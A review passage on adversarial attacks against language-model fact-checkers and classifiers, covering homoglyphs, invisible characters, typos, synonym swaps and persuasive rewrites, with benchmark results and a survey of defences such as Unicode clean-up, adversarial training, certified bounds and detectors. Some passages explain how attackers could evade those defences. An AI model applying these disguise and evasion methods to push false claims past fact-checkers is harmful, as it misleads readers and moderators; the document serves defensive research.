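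A language model can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This lets it restate the claim with correct spelling, but the extra reasoning also creates more chances for error.

An attacker usually sees only the verdict, perhaps with a written justification. The attacker must therefore search using verdicts alone (as PivotAttack does), practice on a substitute model, or edit the text without any feedback.

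### FactEval's seventeen edits

*FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) tested edits made without querying the models. A program altered randomly chosen words in 9,999 FEVER claims, split equally among the three verdicts, and left the evidence unchanged.

They prompted Mistral 7B (2023), Gemma 7B (2024) and Llama 3 8B (2024), and trained a BERT classifier for comparison. The Mistral and Gemma models had been trained to follow instructions. The Llama model was the base version, which had not, and this may explain its low starting accuracy.

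The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 33. The last two columns come from chain-of-thought prompting, which here meant adding "Think step by step" to the prompt. For sound-alike spellings, homoglyphs and LEET, the figures use the heavier of two settings, 50%. LEET is an internet style that replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols.

| Edit to the claim | BERT | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Mistral, step by step | Gemma, step by step |
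|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 57 | 73 | 77 | 81 | 72 |
| "did not" to "didn't" | 81 | 48 | 70 | 76 | 76 | 66 |
| "didn't" to "did not" | 82 | 47 | 70 | 76 | 76 | 66 |
| Numbers spelled out | 82 | 47 | 70 | 75 | 76 | 66 |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 81 | 47 | 70 | 74 | 75 | 65 |
| "was" to "were" | 82 | 44 | 68 | 74 | 76 | 64 |
| One word repeated | 81 | 43 | 68 | 73 | 75 | 64 |
| Opening words repeated at the end | 79 | 42 | 68 | 75 | 76 | 64 |
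| "and true is true" added three times | 80 | 45 | 67 | 74 | 76 | 66 |
| Words in random order | 73 | 36 | 60 | 65 | 58 | 52 |
| Sound-alike spellings | 64 | 40 | 65 | 70 | 74 | 65 |
| One typing error | 75 | 44 | 67 | 72 | 74 | 63 |
| Letters swapped within words | 72 | 39 | 66 | 70 | 72 | 63 |
| Letter repeated | 76 | 43 | 68 | 73 | 74 | 62 |
| Letter inserted | 75 | 42 | 67 | 73 | 74 | 62 |
| Letter deleted | 75 | 43 | 66 | 73 | 73 | 61 |
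| Homoglyphs | 71 | 48 | 63 | 67 | 65 | 57 |
| LEET | 49 | 37 | 47 | 51 | 43 | 44 |

Part of every drop probably has a cause other than the edit itself. BERT lost 13 points when "did not" was written as "didn't" and 12 when numbers were spelled out, although a claim such as "Annie is the title of a work" contains nothing for either edit to change. Llama's accuracy fell as much with contractions as with homoglyphs. A shared cause, such as a difference in how the researchers prepared the edited sets, would explain this pattern.

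The contraction row is therefore a better baseline than the top row. Against that baseline, homoglyphs lowered BERT's score by about 10 points, Gemma's by 9 and Mistral's by 8, but didn't lower Llama's. Synonyms lowered every model's score by less than 2 points, but the program replaced only adjectives and didn't search for damaging words. LEET did the most harm, but readers can see the changed characters. Some of the homoglyphs are visible too, as in the example that turns "Annie" into "Aññie".

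The paper also reports an "attack success rate", such as 14% for homoglyphs against Mistral. In most rows, this rate equals the relative fall in accuracy, so an edit that corrects a wrong verdict cancels out one that causes an error. The rate isn't directly comparable with BODEGA's confusion rate, which counts every changed verdict.

Step-by-step prompting raised Mistral's accuracy by 8 points on unedited claims, but by only about 3 after homoglyph edits. It lowered Mistral's accuracy on claims with LEET or jumbled words. Gemma appears to do worse with reasoning throughout, but the paper's results for this model are inconsistent. The main results list Gemma's accuracy as 77% without worked examples in the prompt and 61% with them, while the breakdown by type of claim shows roughly the reverse. If the breakdown is right, reasoning improved Gemma's accuracy.

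In many of the errors, the verdict changed to "not enough info", as in Abdelnabi and Fritz's tests on disguised evidence. Homoglyphs in "Benjamin Franklin was born in 1790" changed all three language models' verdicts from "refuted" to "not enough info". But homoglyphs can also lead a model to accept a false claim. Gemma labeled "The Wonder Years was only a book" as "supported" when the claim contained homoglyphs.

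FactEval treats the correct verdict as unchanged after its edits, but some edits change it. In a true claim about a film's release, the letter-swapping edit also swapped digits, turning 1997 into 1979. Llama and Gemma correctly answered "refuted" for the altered claim, but FactEval counted this as an error. The synonym program changed the title *A Good Day to Die Hard* to "A nice Day to Die Hard". Randomly reordering words can also change who did what to whom.

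### Disguised text and newer models

FactEval tested language models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so its results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. Most tests of newer models use other tasks.

Zhuo and colleagues ran the heaviest test of invisible characters, inserting them after every character of each maths problem. With one after each character, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.5%, and with three it fell to 70.6%. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one and to 2.2% with three. The attacks in *Bad Characters* made at most five edits to a whole text, so DeepSeek-Reasoner would probably have little trouble with them.

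The models that handled the altered text well often did so by rewriting it. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B began 67% of its answers by writing out the problem in clean text, while Llama 3.1 70B did this in 5%. When Qwen3's clean version was accurate, its answer was correct 93% of the time. It restored whole words at once rather than removing the extra characters one by one, which suggests it had recognised the words before writing them.

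In May 2026, *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* described similar repairs by ChatGPT and Gemini. The models answered a well-known textbook question even after the researchers had changed nearly all of its characters, making it hard for people to read. They also restored a word that the researchers had deleted. The paper's explanation is that the models had seen the question in training and fell back on the familiar version.

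The researchers also used this habit to fool the models. They changed a question about the product of x and y to one about 7x and y, then replaced the 7 with a look-alike character. ChatGPT ignored the unfamiliar character and proved the original statement about x and y. The method also worked on Claude in early trials, which covered only a few questions.

A fact-checker could make the same mistake. If it ignored a disguised "only" in the claim about David Bowie, it would check a claim that the evidence doesn't refute. A false claim that differs from a familiar truth by one disguised word might therefore be harder to check than one with a few random homoglyphs, but FactEval doesn't test this because its edits are random.

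Ordinary typing errors still affected a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (2026). In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one letter in 10% of the words in four sets of questions. They tested the model with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. The table shows average accuracy across the four sets, in per cent.

| Model | No errors | Neighbouring key pressed | Two letters swapped |
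|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 more vulnerable to typing errors, but it helped Qwen3-30B with invisible characters, raising its accuracy from 43.4% to 57.5%. These averages probably overstate the risk to a fact-checker because they include maths problems, where altered numbers caused most of the failures. If a typing error turns "48" into "84", nobody can recover the original question from the text.

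Of the four tasks, answering a yes-or-no question about a passage is the most similar to claim verification. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters lost between 5 and 12 points on it. Zhu and colleagues also tested a model with 70 billion parameters and found that its accuracy on this task was stable, although it lost 13 points on maths when letters were swapped. If GPT-5.4 follows the same pattern, most of its losses came from tasks less like fact-checking.

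### When the correct verdict changes

In FactEval, a model fails by changing a verdict that should stay the same. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) also tests for the opposite failure, in which a model keeps answering "true" after altered numbers have made a true claim false. A system that ignored every edit would be perfectly robust in the first kind of test and get every altered claim wrong in the second.

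Aarnes and Setty took numerical claims from fact-checking websites, with the evidence for each, and excluded those with conflicting evidence. They also made some edits that kept true claims true, such as replacing "25 percent" with "between 20 and 30 percent". The table gives accuracy in per cent for GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-4o (August 2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) without its reasoning mode. The prompts contained no worked examples.

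| Version of a true claim | Correct verdict | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 76.2 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| Right number, in words | True | 77.0 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| Right number, rounded | True | 75.3 | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| Range containing the number | True | 73.4 | 55.3 | 43.9 |
| Wrong number, in words | False | 86.4 | 73.2 | 83.6 |
| Wrong number, rounded | False | 93.5 | 88.8 | 95.3 |
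| Range without the number | False | 92.0 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| Random number | False | 89.2 | 90.6 | 96.7 |
| Minus sign before a percentage | False | 33.3 | 47.1 | 54.9 |
| Digits hidden by # signs | False | 19.7 | 19.3 | 25.8 |

The models caught most of the plainly wrong numbers. GPT-5 scored higher on them than on the original true claims, but this doesn't show that the edits helped it, because models in the study were generally better at recognising false claims than true ones. GPT-5 was right on 95.2% of unedited false claims.

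The lowest scores come from minus signs and hidden digits. Aarnes and Setty read the reasoning of Gemini and Qwen3 and found that the models often treated a minus sign as a typing error and filled in hidden digits from the evidence. The same kind of repair lets a model read a disguised word. It helps when the original text was right, but here it hid the change that made the claim false.

Both results are weaker evidence against the models than they appear. A person might also read "-4%" as "4%" with a stray hyphen, and the test had only 51 such claims. A claim with its number hidden is arguably unverifiable rather than false, but the models could answer only "true" or "false".

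The edits that kept claims true are closer to the attacks in earlier sections. Replacing exact figures with ranges cut Gemini's accuracy by 39 points, GPT-4o's by 25 and GPT-5's by 3. If the range is as true as the exact figure, then each new "false" verdict was flipped by a harmless edit, but these flips don't help anyone spread a false claim.

A liar could benefit from the opposite error, where a model accepts a wrong number. In the paper's opening example, a claim gives a company's revenue as fifty million dollars, the evidence gives 5,000,000, and the model labels the claim true. This is an ordinary fact-checking mistake about a new false claim, and it doesn't show that an edit can disguise a false claim the model would otherwise refute.

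### Rewriting the whole claim

A disguised name is less of a problem for a language model that searches the web. The model usually interprets the claim before writing its own search terms, so it can put the name back into ordinary letters. It may also find an article in which journalists have already checked the claim.

Ou and colleagues tested their attack, DECEIVE-AFC, on three search-enabled fact-checkers: HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME. DECEIVE-AFC rewrites the whole claim, for example by describing a person indirectly, adding irrelevant facts or using double negatives. They also ran four of FactEval's edits on the same 1,642 claims. The table shows the fact-checkers' percentage accuracy under two of those edits and under DECEIVE-AFC.

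| Attack | HiSS | LEMMA | DEFAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 66.1 | 78.7 |
| Letters swapped | 70.1 | 59.1 | 73.1 |
| Homoglyphs | 69.1 | 59.7 | 71.9 |
| Whole claim rewritten | 61.9 | 51.1 | 53.7 |

Homoglyphs produced a wrong verdict on 7 to 9% of claims and rewriting on 19 to 31%. These rates count only texts that passed checks on meaning. Sound-alike spellings succeeded about as often as homoglyphs, and LEET succeeded at most 12% of the time. HiSS often gave no verdict on LEET claims because it couldn't interpret them.

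The comparison favours rewriting because DECEIVE-AFC refined each claim over several rounds, using a substitute fact-checker's answers, while FactEval's edits are random. The results therefore show that random homoglyphs do limited damage to these systems, but leave open how much carefully chosen ones could do.

*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared persuasive rewrites of claims with typing errors and synonym substitutions. A language model rewrote claims using 15 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and vague wording. One rewrite changed "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months". The fact-checking models received the correct evidence. On FEVER, the accuracy of a Llama 3 8B model trained for the task fell from 90.3% to 84.7% with random typing errors, 81.5% with random synonyms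 and 76.1% with a randomly chosen persuasion technique. Without that training, the same model's accuracy when prompted fell from 89.3% to 77.1% with a randomly chosen persuasion technique.

Most of this damage affected true claims. In tests on a RoBERTa classifier with the same FEVER evidence, a randomly chosen persuasion technique made the classifier accept 7% of the claims it had correctly refuted and reject 39% of those it had correctly supported. An attacker who could try all 15 techniques and keep the most damaging one got it to accept 76% of the refuted claims. Against the prompted Llama model, this attacker reduced overall accuracy to 15.3%.

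That last attacker's success partly depends on invalid rewrites. In a sample that Leite and colleagues checked by hand, about 10% of rewrites no longer had the original correct verdict, usually because they had become too vague to verify. If one rewrite in ten is invalid, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of a claim's 15 versions is invalid is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79

In tests for *AtomEval*, annotators judged 217 of 420 language-model rewrites of FEVER claims to be invalid. An attacker who keeps the most damaging rewrite may often pick an invalid one. How often a rewrite is valid also depends heavily on how the model produces it.

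## Defences

A 2025 survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues counted 53 published attacks on fact-checking and found published defences against only 13 of them. Defences from related tasks work against some of the others, but each stops only certain kinds of edit.

| Edit | Possible defence |
|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | Delete them |
| Direction codes and backspaces | Carry out their instructions, or read the text as an image |
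| Look-alike letters | Map them to Latin letters |
| Typing errors and split words | Correct the spelling |
| Synonyms | Train on attacked texts, merge or randomise synonyms, prove bounds, or detect the edit |
| Words that change the claim | None needed, because the verdict should follow the new claim |

A defence can work against existing attacks and fail once attackers know about it. Most of the experiments below used attacks designed without the defence in mind, so their results are best cases.

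### Cleaning up characters

Clean-up turns a disguised text back into ordinary characters before the tokeniser reads it:

1. Delete invisible characters. This rejoins "only" if a zero-width space has split it.
2. Apply Unicode normalisation. The NFKC form replaces variants of a character, such as extra-wide or decorative Latin letters, with the plain version. It leaves a Cyrillic "о" alone.
3. Look up the remaining characters in a table of look-alikes and replace them with Latin letters. Only this step repairs an "only" that begins with a Cyrillic "о".

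Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested these steps in October 2026 on nine detectors of machine-written text. They applied the look-alike table before normalisation, an order that can miss some characters. For example, normalisation turns a decorative Greek alpha into an ordinary one, which the table must then turn into a Latin "a".

Each detector was set to flag 1% of unedited human texts. Adding zero-width characters made one detector flag 98% of human texts. Clean-up brought this back to 1% and exactly restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters. After clean-up, all nine detectors caught as much machine-written text as they had before the attack.

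Look-alike letters were harder to repair. The table compares a short list of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list of confusable characters. The texts came from two collections with different attacks, and the last three rows cover only the first collection.

| | 47 pairs | Unicode's list (1,861 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered letters restored, first collection | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Altered letters restored, second collection | 61.8% | 98.0% |
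| Detection after clean-up, compared with unattacked texts | 86–104% | 80–105% |
| Detectors that flagged more unedited human texts | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Unedited texts that clean-up changed | 2.8% | 15.3% |

The full list restored more letters but did not fully restore detection. It did worse than the short list for four detectors and about the same or slightly better for the other five. One reason is that it sometimes restores the wrong letter, such as a lowercase "l" for a capital "I". The short list did well on the first collection partly because Shill and Nandi had built it around the letters used in that attack.

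The result for zero-width characters should also hold for fact-checking, because a classifier can't be affected by characters it never receives. The result for look-alikes applies less well. A few leftover look-alikes hardly matter in a long text, but one in the word "only" may be enough to flip the verdict on a short claim. An attacker who knows the table of look-alikes can also choose a character that it lacks. A fact-checker therefore has more reason to use a long table than a detector of machine-written text does, but even a long table can substitute the wrong letter, turning a disguised "Iraq" into "lraq" with a lowercase L.

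Normalisation can also damage numbers. NFKC turns "10⁶" into "106", so a claim about a million people becomes a claim about 106. A fact-checker should handle superscripts and fractions separately.

These defences do more harm in other languages, which Shill and Nandi did not test. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, is made up entirely of letters that look Latin, and the table would turn it into "cop". Persian and several Indian languages use zero-width characters to control how letters join, so deleting all of them can change the spelling of ordinary words. A system can limit the damage by mapping letters only in words that mix alphabets, but it will then miss an English word written entirely in look-alikes.

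Before a clean-up program deletes direction codes and backspaces, it has to put the letters in the order readers see and remove the letters that the backspaces erase. BERT's tokeniser deletes the codes without doing this, so it turns two disguised versions of "only" into "ylno" and "onxly". A simpler policy is to reject texts that contain backspaces, since ordinary posts have no use for them, but direction codes have legitimate uses in texts that mix English with Arabic or Hebrew.

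### Spelling correction and reading text as an image

Typing errors such as "olny" contain only ordinary letters, so character clean-up doesn't change them. A spelling corrector, such as the word-recognition model Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton proposed in 2019, can repair them before classification. In 2020, Jones, Jia and colleagues instead gave different misspellings of a word the same code.

Both approaches are riskier for claims than for film reviews, because claims contain many rare names. A corrector might change "Teck was a professional athlete" to "Tech was a professional athlete", and the fact-checker would then look for evidence about the wrong subject. A corrector may also miss an error that produces another correct word, such as "old" for "sold". Repairing split words such as "Jamaic a" requires a corrector that can join pieces as well as change letters.

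A system can also render the text as an image and read it with optical character recognition. This defeats all the disguises that rely on a difference between the stored characters and their appearance on screen. Zero-width characters disappear, letters stored in reverse come out in reading order, and a good look-alike is read as the letter it resembles. Typing errors and synonyms remain because they change the visible text.

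Reading images takes more computing than looking up characters, and the recogniser makes mistakes, particularly with pairs such as "I" and "l". An attacker who knows which recogniser the system uses could search for shapes that people read correctly but the recogniser misreads.

### Training on attacked texts

Synonym attacks leave no unusual characters to clean up. The most common defence against them is adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data with their correct labels. The classifier then learns to give the original and attacked versions the same label.

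The RoBERTa model in the 2024 CheckThat! contest provides the most direct test on claims. Przybyła and colleagues trained it for one pass on the ordinary data. They then ran BERT-ATTACK on the whole fact-checking training set and trained the model for another pass on the original texts and the successful attacks. The table shows the percentage of verdicts each attack flipped, with propaganda detection for comparison.

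| Attack | Fact-checking, BERT | Fact-checking, trained RoBERTa | Propaganda, BERT | Propaganda, trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 77 | 79 | 70 | 32 |
| DeepWordBug | 53 | 46 | 36 | 17 |
| MMU_NLP | 73 | 68 | 47 | 40 |
| TurQUaz | 100 | 100 | 68 | 26 |
| Palöri | 98 | 100 | 97 | 54 |
| OpenFact | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 |
| TextTrojaners | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| SINAI | 97 | 50 | 43 | 31 |

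In fact-checking, BERT-ATTACK flipped slightly more verdicts on the adversarially trained RoBERTa than on plain BERT, even though the training had used BERT-ATTACK. Only SINAI's attack did much worse on RoBERTa, and the difference would nearly disappear using the team's own, much higher figure for that model. In propaganda detection, several attacks succeeded much less often against a model trained the same way.

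The two columns for each task compare different base models, so they can't isolate the effect of the extra training. RoBERTa has a different tokeniser from BERT and was trained on more text. A fair test would be to attack the same RoBERTa model with and without the extra training.

The attacked texts may explain the poor result on claims. BERT-ATTACK often changes what a claim states, as when it turned 1986 into 1987. If the training set keeps the old label for such a claim, the classifier learns to ignore the year. The propaganda task has less of this problem because a sentence can lose a fact and still be propaganda. Some of RoBERTa's flipped predictions may also be correct, because the attack changed whether the claim was true.

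*destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) supports the caution about base models. The researchers trained five Bangla sentiment classifiers on attacked texts. The BAE attack still succeeded 51.7% of the time against classifiers trained on the widest mixture of attacks, compared with 56.2% against those trained on paraphrases alone. The base model made a bigger difference. Averaged over all the training mixtures, BAE succeeded 40.2% of the time against the most robust model and 64.2% against the least robust. They give no success rates for the same models before this training, so the study can't show how much the training helped.

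Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs only slightly, as the comparison of synonym defences below shows. Its weakness is that an attacker can search for edits that the training set lacked.

### Training on altered numbers

For numerical claims, training on edited texts worked much better. Aarnes and Setty trained models on the kinds of edit they had used in earlier tests, such as writing numbers as words or replacing them with ranges (*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, October 2026). Some edits kept a true claim true, and others made it false.

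Aarnes and Setty gave every edited claim its new correct label, so a claim with a changed year did not keep its old verdict. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by adjusting a small set of added weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent. All the edited claims were originally true.

| Model | Unedited true claims | Still true after the edit | Made false by the edit |
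|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted | 78.1 | 80.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 74.7 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 86.4 | 84.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unedited claims | 95.8 | 95.8 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on both | 93.2 | 91.4 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on edited claims | 94.7 | 94.5 | 98.7 |

The model trained only on unedited claims would look extremely robust in a test that used only harmless edits, because its accuracy stayed at 95.8% on claims that remained true. But it also kept labelling claims as true when the number was wrong, and detected only 8.7% of those claims. The two models trained on edited claims detected nearly all of them, but were 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate on unedited true claims and at most about 1 point less accurate on unedited false claims.

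The comparison shows that training can fix a specific weakness in a small model. It doesn't show that a small model is generally better at checking numbers, because GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini had no training on this dataset.

The training generalised unevenly to new edits. When the training data left out examples of hidden digits, the model recognised only 13.4% of false claims with hidden digits as false. When it left out numbers written as words, the model caught 62.0% of wrong numbers written that way. Leaving out random numbers made little difference. On Spanish claims made false by an edit, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 97.1% without any Spanish training data, but the untrained model gave a readable answer for only 175 of these 717 claims.

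The gap was larger when the evidence was changed. Aarnes and Setty used pairs of real Wikipedia sentences that differed by a number, so that one supported the claim and the other refuted it. The model trained on both edited and unedited claims was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the prompted model. It accepted "$24.9 million" as evidence for a claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million". It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were close, without accounting for "more than". Training on changes to both claims and evidence raised accuracy to about 98% on each test.

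A fixed program made all the edits to the claims. No attacker searched for wording that would fool the trained model, so the 98.7% doesn't measure performance against someone who knows how the model was trained.

### Giving synonyms the same code

Synonym encoding gives similar words the same code before the text reaches the classifier. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, built an encoder from the same kind of corrected word vectors that TextFooler uses. It goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest. For each word without a code, it finds up to ten neighbours within a set distance. The word takes the code of the nearest neighbour that has one, or becomes its own code if none does. Any neighbours still without a code then get the same code as the word.

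If "sold" and "peddled" share a code, replacing one with the other doesn't change the classifier's input. The table compares this method with adversarial training and certified bounds, explained below. It shows a BiLSTM's accuracy in per cent, first on ordinary texts and then under PWWS, the WordNet-based attack. In this comparison, PWWS and the defences all used synonyms from the corrected vectors.

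| Defence | Film reviews | Under attack | News topics | Under attack | Question topics | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 1.8 | 92.5 | 29.0 | 72.3 | 17.3 |
| Adversarial training | 90.3 | 3.2 | 92.5 | 53.5 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| Certified bounds | 78.2 | 74.0 | 89.1 | 75.5 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| Synonym encoding | 87.6 | 76.1 | 91.4 | 87.5 | 70.2 | 57.2 |

Synonym encoding gave the best protection in these tests and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1 to 2 points. It also worked on BERT, raising accuracy under PWWS attack from 40.7% to 89.3% on film reviews and from 68.0% to 88.5% on news, while lowering ordinary accuracy by 2.8 and 0.5 points respectively. Adversarial training helped much less, perhaps because Wang and colleagues could attack only a tenth of the training texts. The results under attack come from samples of 200 texts, so differences of a few points mean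 little.

The encoder and the attacks take their synonyms from the same source. This favours the encoder, because it had already merged many of the words the attacks would try. An attacker who knew this could instead take replacements from a masked language model and keep only those whose code differs from the original word's.

Merging words is also a bigger problem for claims than for news topics. If "Jamaica" and "Trinidad" had the same code, the classifier couldn't tell a claim about one from evidence about the other. Two words can share a code without being close neighbours, because each can take its code from a word between them. Losing a single word, such as "only", can change the meaning of a seven-word claim. Wang and colleagues argue that lost distinctions matter little, but their evidence comes from news reports, which can lose a tenth of their words and keep their topic. Replacing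 10% of the words in those reports with arbitrary words lowered accuracy by only 2.4%. A fact-checking encoder would at least have to leave names, numbers, negations and words such as "only" out of its groups.

### Random substitution and voting

A defender can also replace words at random, so that the attacker can't predict exactly what text the classifier will receive. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) applies this method during both training and use. In each round of training, a program swaps a random selection of words in each text for synonyms and keeps the label, so the classifier trains on many versions of the text. The program also makes random swaps in each new text before the classifier labels it, which may remove the words the attacker chose.

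With a BiLSTM on film reviews, random substitution raised accuracy under PWWS from 27.3% to 79.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.5% to 86.5%. On news topics, it raised accuracy under attack from 70.4% to 88.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.3 points. These results don't show whether random substitution is better or worse than synonym encoding, because the attacks weren't equally strong. PWWS reduced the undefended BiLSTM's accuracy on film reviews to 27.3% here, but to 1.8% in the experiments by Wang, Jin and colleagues.

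Wang and Wang classify one random version of each text. A system could instead classify several and take a vote. If each version independently has a probability *q* of getting the right verdict, the probability that at least two out of three are right is

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

If each of three versions independently gets the right verdict with probability *q*, a majority vote is right with probability 0.896 for *q* = 0.8 and 0.352 for *q* = 0.4. Voting therefore lowers accuracy when each version is more likely to be wrong than right. It also takes three times as much computing as classifying one version.

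Randomly swapping words before the classifier reads the text interferes with the attacker's search, because the same text can get a different score each time and PWWS treats each score as reliable. An attacker who knew about the swaps could recover much of the lost information by submitting every text several times and averaging the scores. The swaps can also change what a claim says, for example by replacing "Jamaica" with "Trinidad".

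### Certified bounds

Certified defences try to prove that no permitted substitution can flip a verdict. In 2019, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues adapted one such method, interval bound propagation, to word substitutions. It starts with a list of permitted replacements for each word. For each number in the word's vector, it finds the lowest and highest values among the replacements. It then calculates how far these ranges could move the numbers in each later layer, up to the final scores.

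For a layer that multiplies its input by weights *W* and adds *b*, the output range is

Wc + b ± |W|r

where *c* is the middle of each input range, *r* is half its width and |W| contains the weights without their signs. Suppose the refuted score minus the supported score is 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.5. The middle value is 2(0.5) − 0.3 = 0.7, and the possible deviation is 2(0.1) + 0.2 = 0.4. The difference must therefore lie between 0.3 and 1.1. Since it is always positive, no permitted replacement can change "refuted" to "supported".

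Interval bound propagation often gives wider bounds than necessary because it treats each coordinate of a word's vector separately. Suppose the permitted words have the vectors (0.4, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.5), and the model computes twice the first coordinate minus the second. The result is 0.7 for all three words, but the method gives a lower limit of 0.3 because it combines the 0.4 from the first word with the 0.5 from the third. This excess width grows from layer to layer, and training a model to keep its bounds narrow makes it less able to tell texts apart.

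This explains why certified training lowered the BiLSTM's ordinary accuracy so much in the table above, by 10 points on film reviews and 13 on question topics. Certified training did better on a simpler convolutional network, which kept 86.0% accuracy under the PWWS attack on news and lost only 2.9 points of ordinary accuracy. Wang and colleagues left BERT out of this part of the comparison because existing methods couldn't calculate useful bounds for such a large model.

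Of these defences, only a certificate holds against every attacker who knows the defence, provided that the attacker uses only replacements from the permitted list. It does not cover a look-alike letter or a word outside the list. The figures in the table are accuracies under one attack, not the share of texts with a certificate. A certificate guarantees the same verdict for every permitted replacement, which is wrong if one of them changes the claim. For example, a certificate covering both 1986 and 1987 would prove that the classifier gives the same verdict for either year.

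### Detecting replaced words

Detectors flag suspicious texts without changing the classifier. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has replaced. RTD-Guard finds the five tokens that look most like replacements, hides them and submits the text to the classifier again. It flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original answer changes by more than about 0.3.

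In one news report about the police, an attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier changed the report's label from science and technology to world news. After RTD-Guard hid the suspicious words, the classifier returned to its original label with 96% confidence.

The tests ran four word-replacement attacks against a BERT classifier on news topics and two sets of reviews. At a setting that flagged 10% of ordinary texts, RTD-Guard caught between 96% and 100% of the attacked ones. A detector based on perplexity caught 14% to 70% at the same false-alarm rate. RTD-Guard processed 2,444 news reports in 35 seconds, while a method that tests every word took 384 seconds. It doesn't change the classifier's accuracy on ordinary texts, but its false alarms can be a serious drawback. If 100 out of 100,000 posts are attacks, RTD-Guard would catch about 98 of them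 and also flag nearly 10,000 ordinary posts.

Claims would probably be harder to defend this way, because hiding five tokens could remove most of a seven-word claim and might change the verdict even on a claim that nobody has altered. Zhu and colleagues report that the words ELECTRA rates least natural in ordinary texts are usually names, rare terms and connecting words, which carry little of the meaning. In a fact-checking claim, though, the name often decides the verdict. The defence may also miss a swap such as "also" for "only", because the new word can look natural.

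The attacked texts came from an existing collection, so none of the attacks was designed to evade RTD-Guard. Anyone can download ELECTRA, so an attacker could use it to reject any replacement that it marked as suspicious.

### Limiting access

Przybyła and colleagues call limited access to the classifier the first barrier against attacks, because the best attacks in the contest needed hundreds or thousands of queries per text. Limiting queries to 50 per text cut BERT-ATTACK's success against BERT on fact-checking by more than half. But the SINAI entry flipped half of the trained RoBERTa's verdicts with about 43 queries per text, so a limit of 50 still leaves enough queries for attacks on short texts. A limit also has to cover similar texts from different accounts, or the attacker can divide the search among the accounts.

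Hiding the classifier's probabilities prevents attackers from ranking words, but the attack in *Bad Characters* worked almost as well without them. That attack used hundreds of queries, so hiding the probabilities is more useful when combined with a strict query limit.

Secrecy and query limits don't stop an attacker from practising on a substitute model, though this works better when the substitute resembles the target. In Wang and colleagues' tests on news-topic classification, PWWS lowered a BiLSTM's accuracy to 29.0% when it attacked that model directly. Texts made to fool an LSTM, a similar network, left the BiLSTM at 67.5% and BERT at 93.0%. Keeping the model's design secret therefore has some value, but less if the owner has adapted a popular public model that the attacker can guess. Both measures also make it harder for outside researchers to find weaknesses.

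### Human review

Human reviewers are a good defence against look-alike letters because they read the same text as everyone else. A reviewer who sees the claim about David Bowie with a Cyrillic "о" will check it as usual. Synonyms are also less of a problem, because the reviewer judges the new claim itself and doesn't need to know that an earlier version existed.

Deciding which posts to send to reviewers is difficult. Checking a claim can take hours, so reviewers couldn't handle the 10,000 false alarms in the RTD-Guard example. The system could instead send a post for review when the classifier gives different verdicts on its raw and cleaned-up versions. This takes only two runs of the classifier, and most posts that aren't attacks should get the same verdict both times. The comparison would miss synonyms, and an attacker who found a character that the clean-up overlooked could still avoid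 review.
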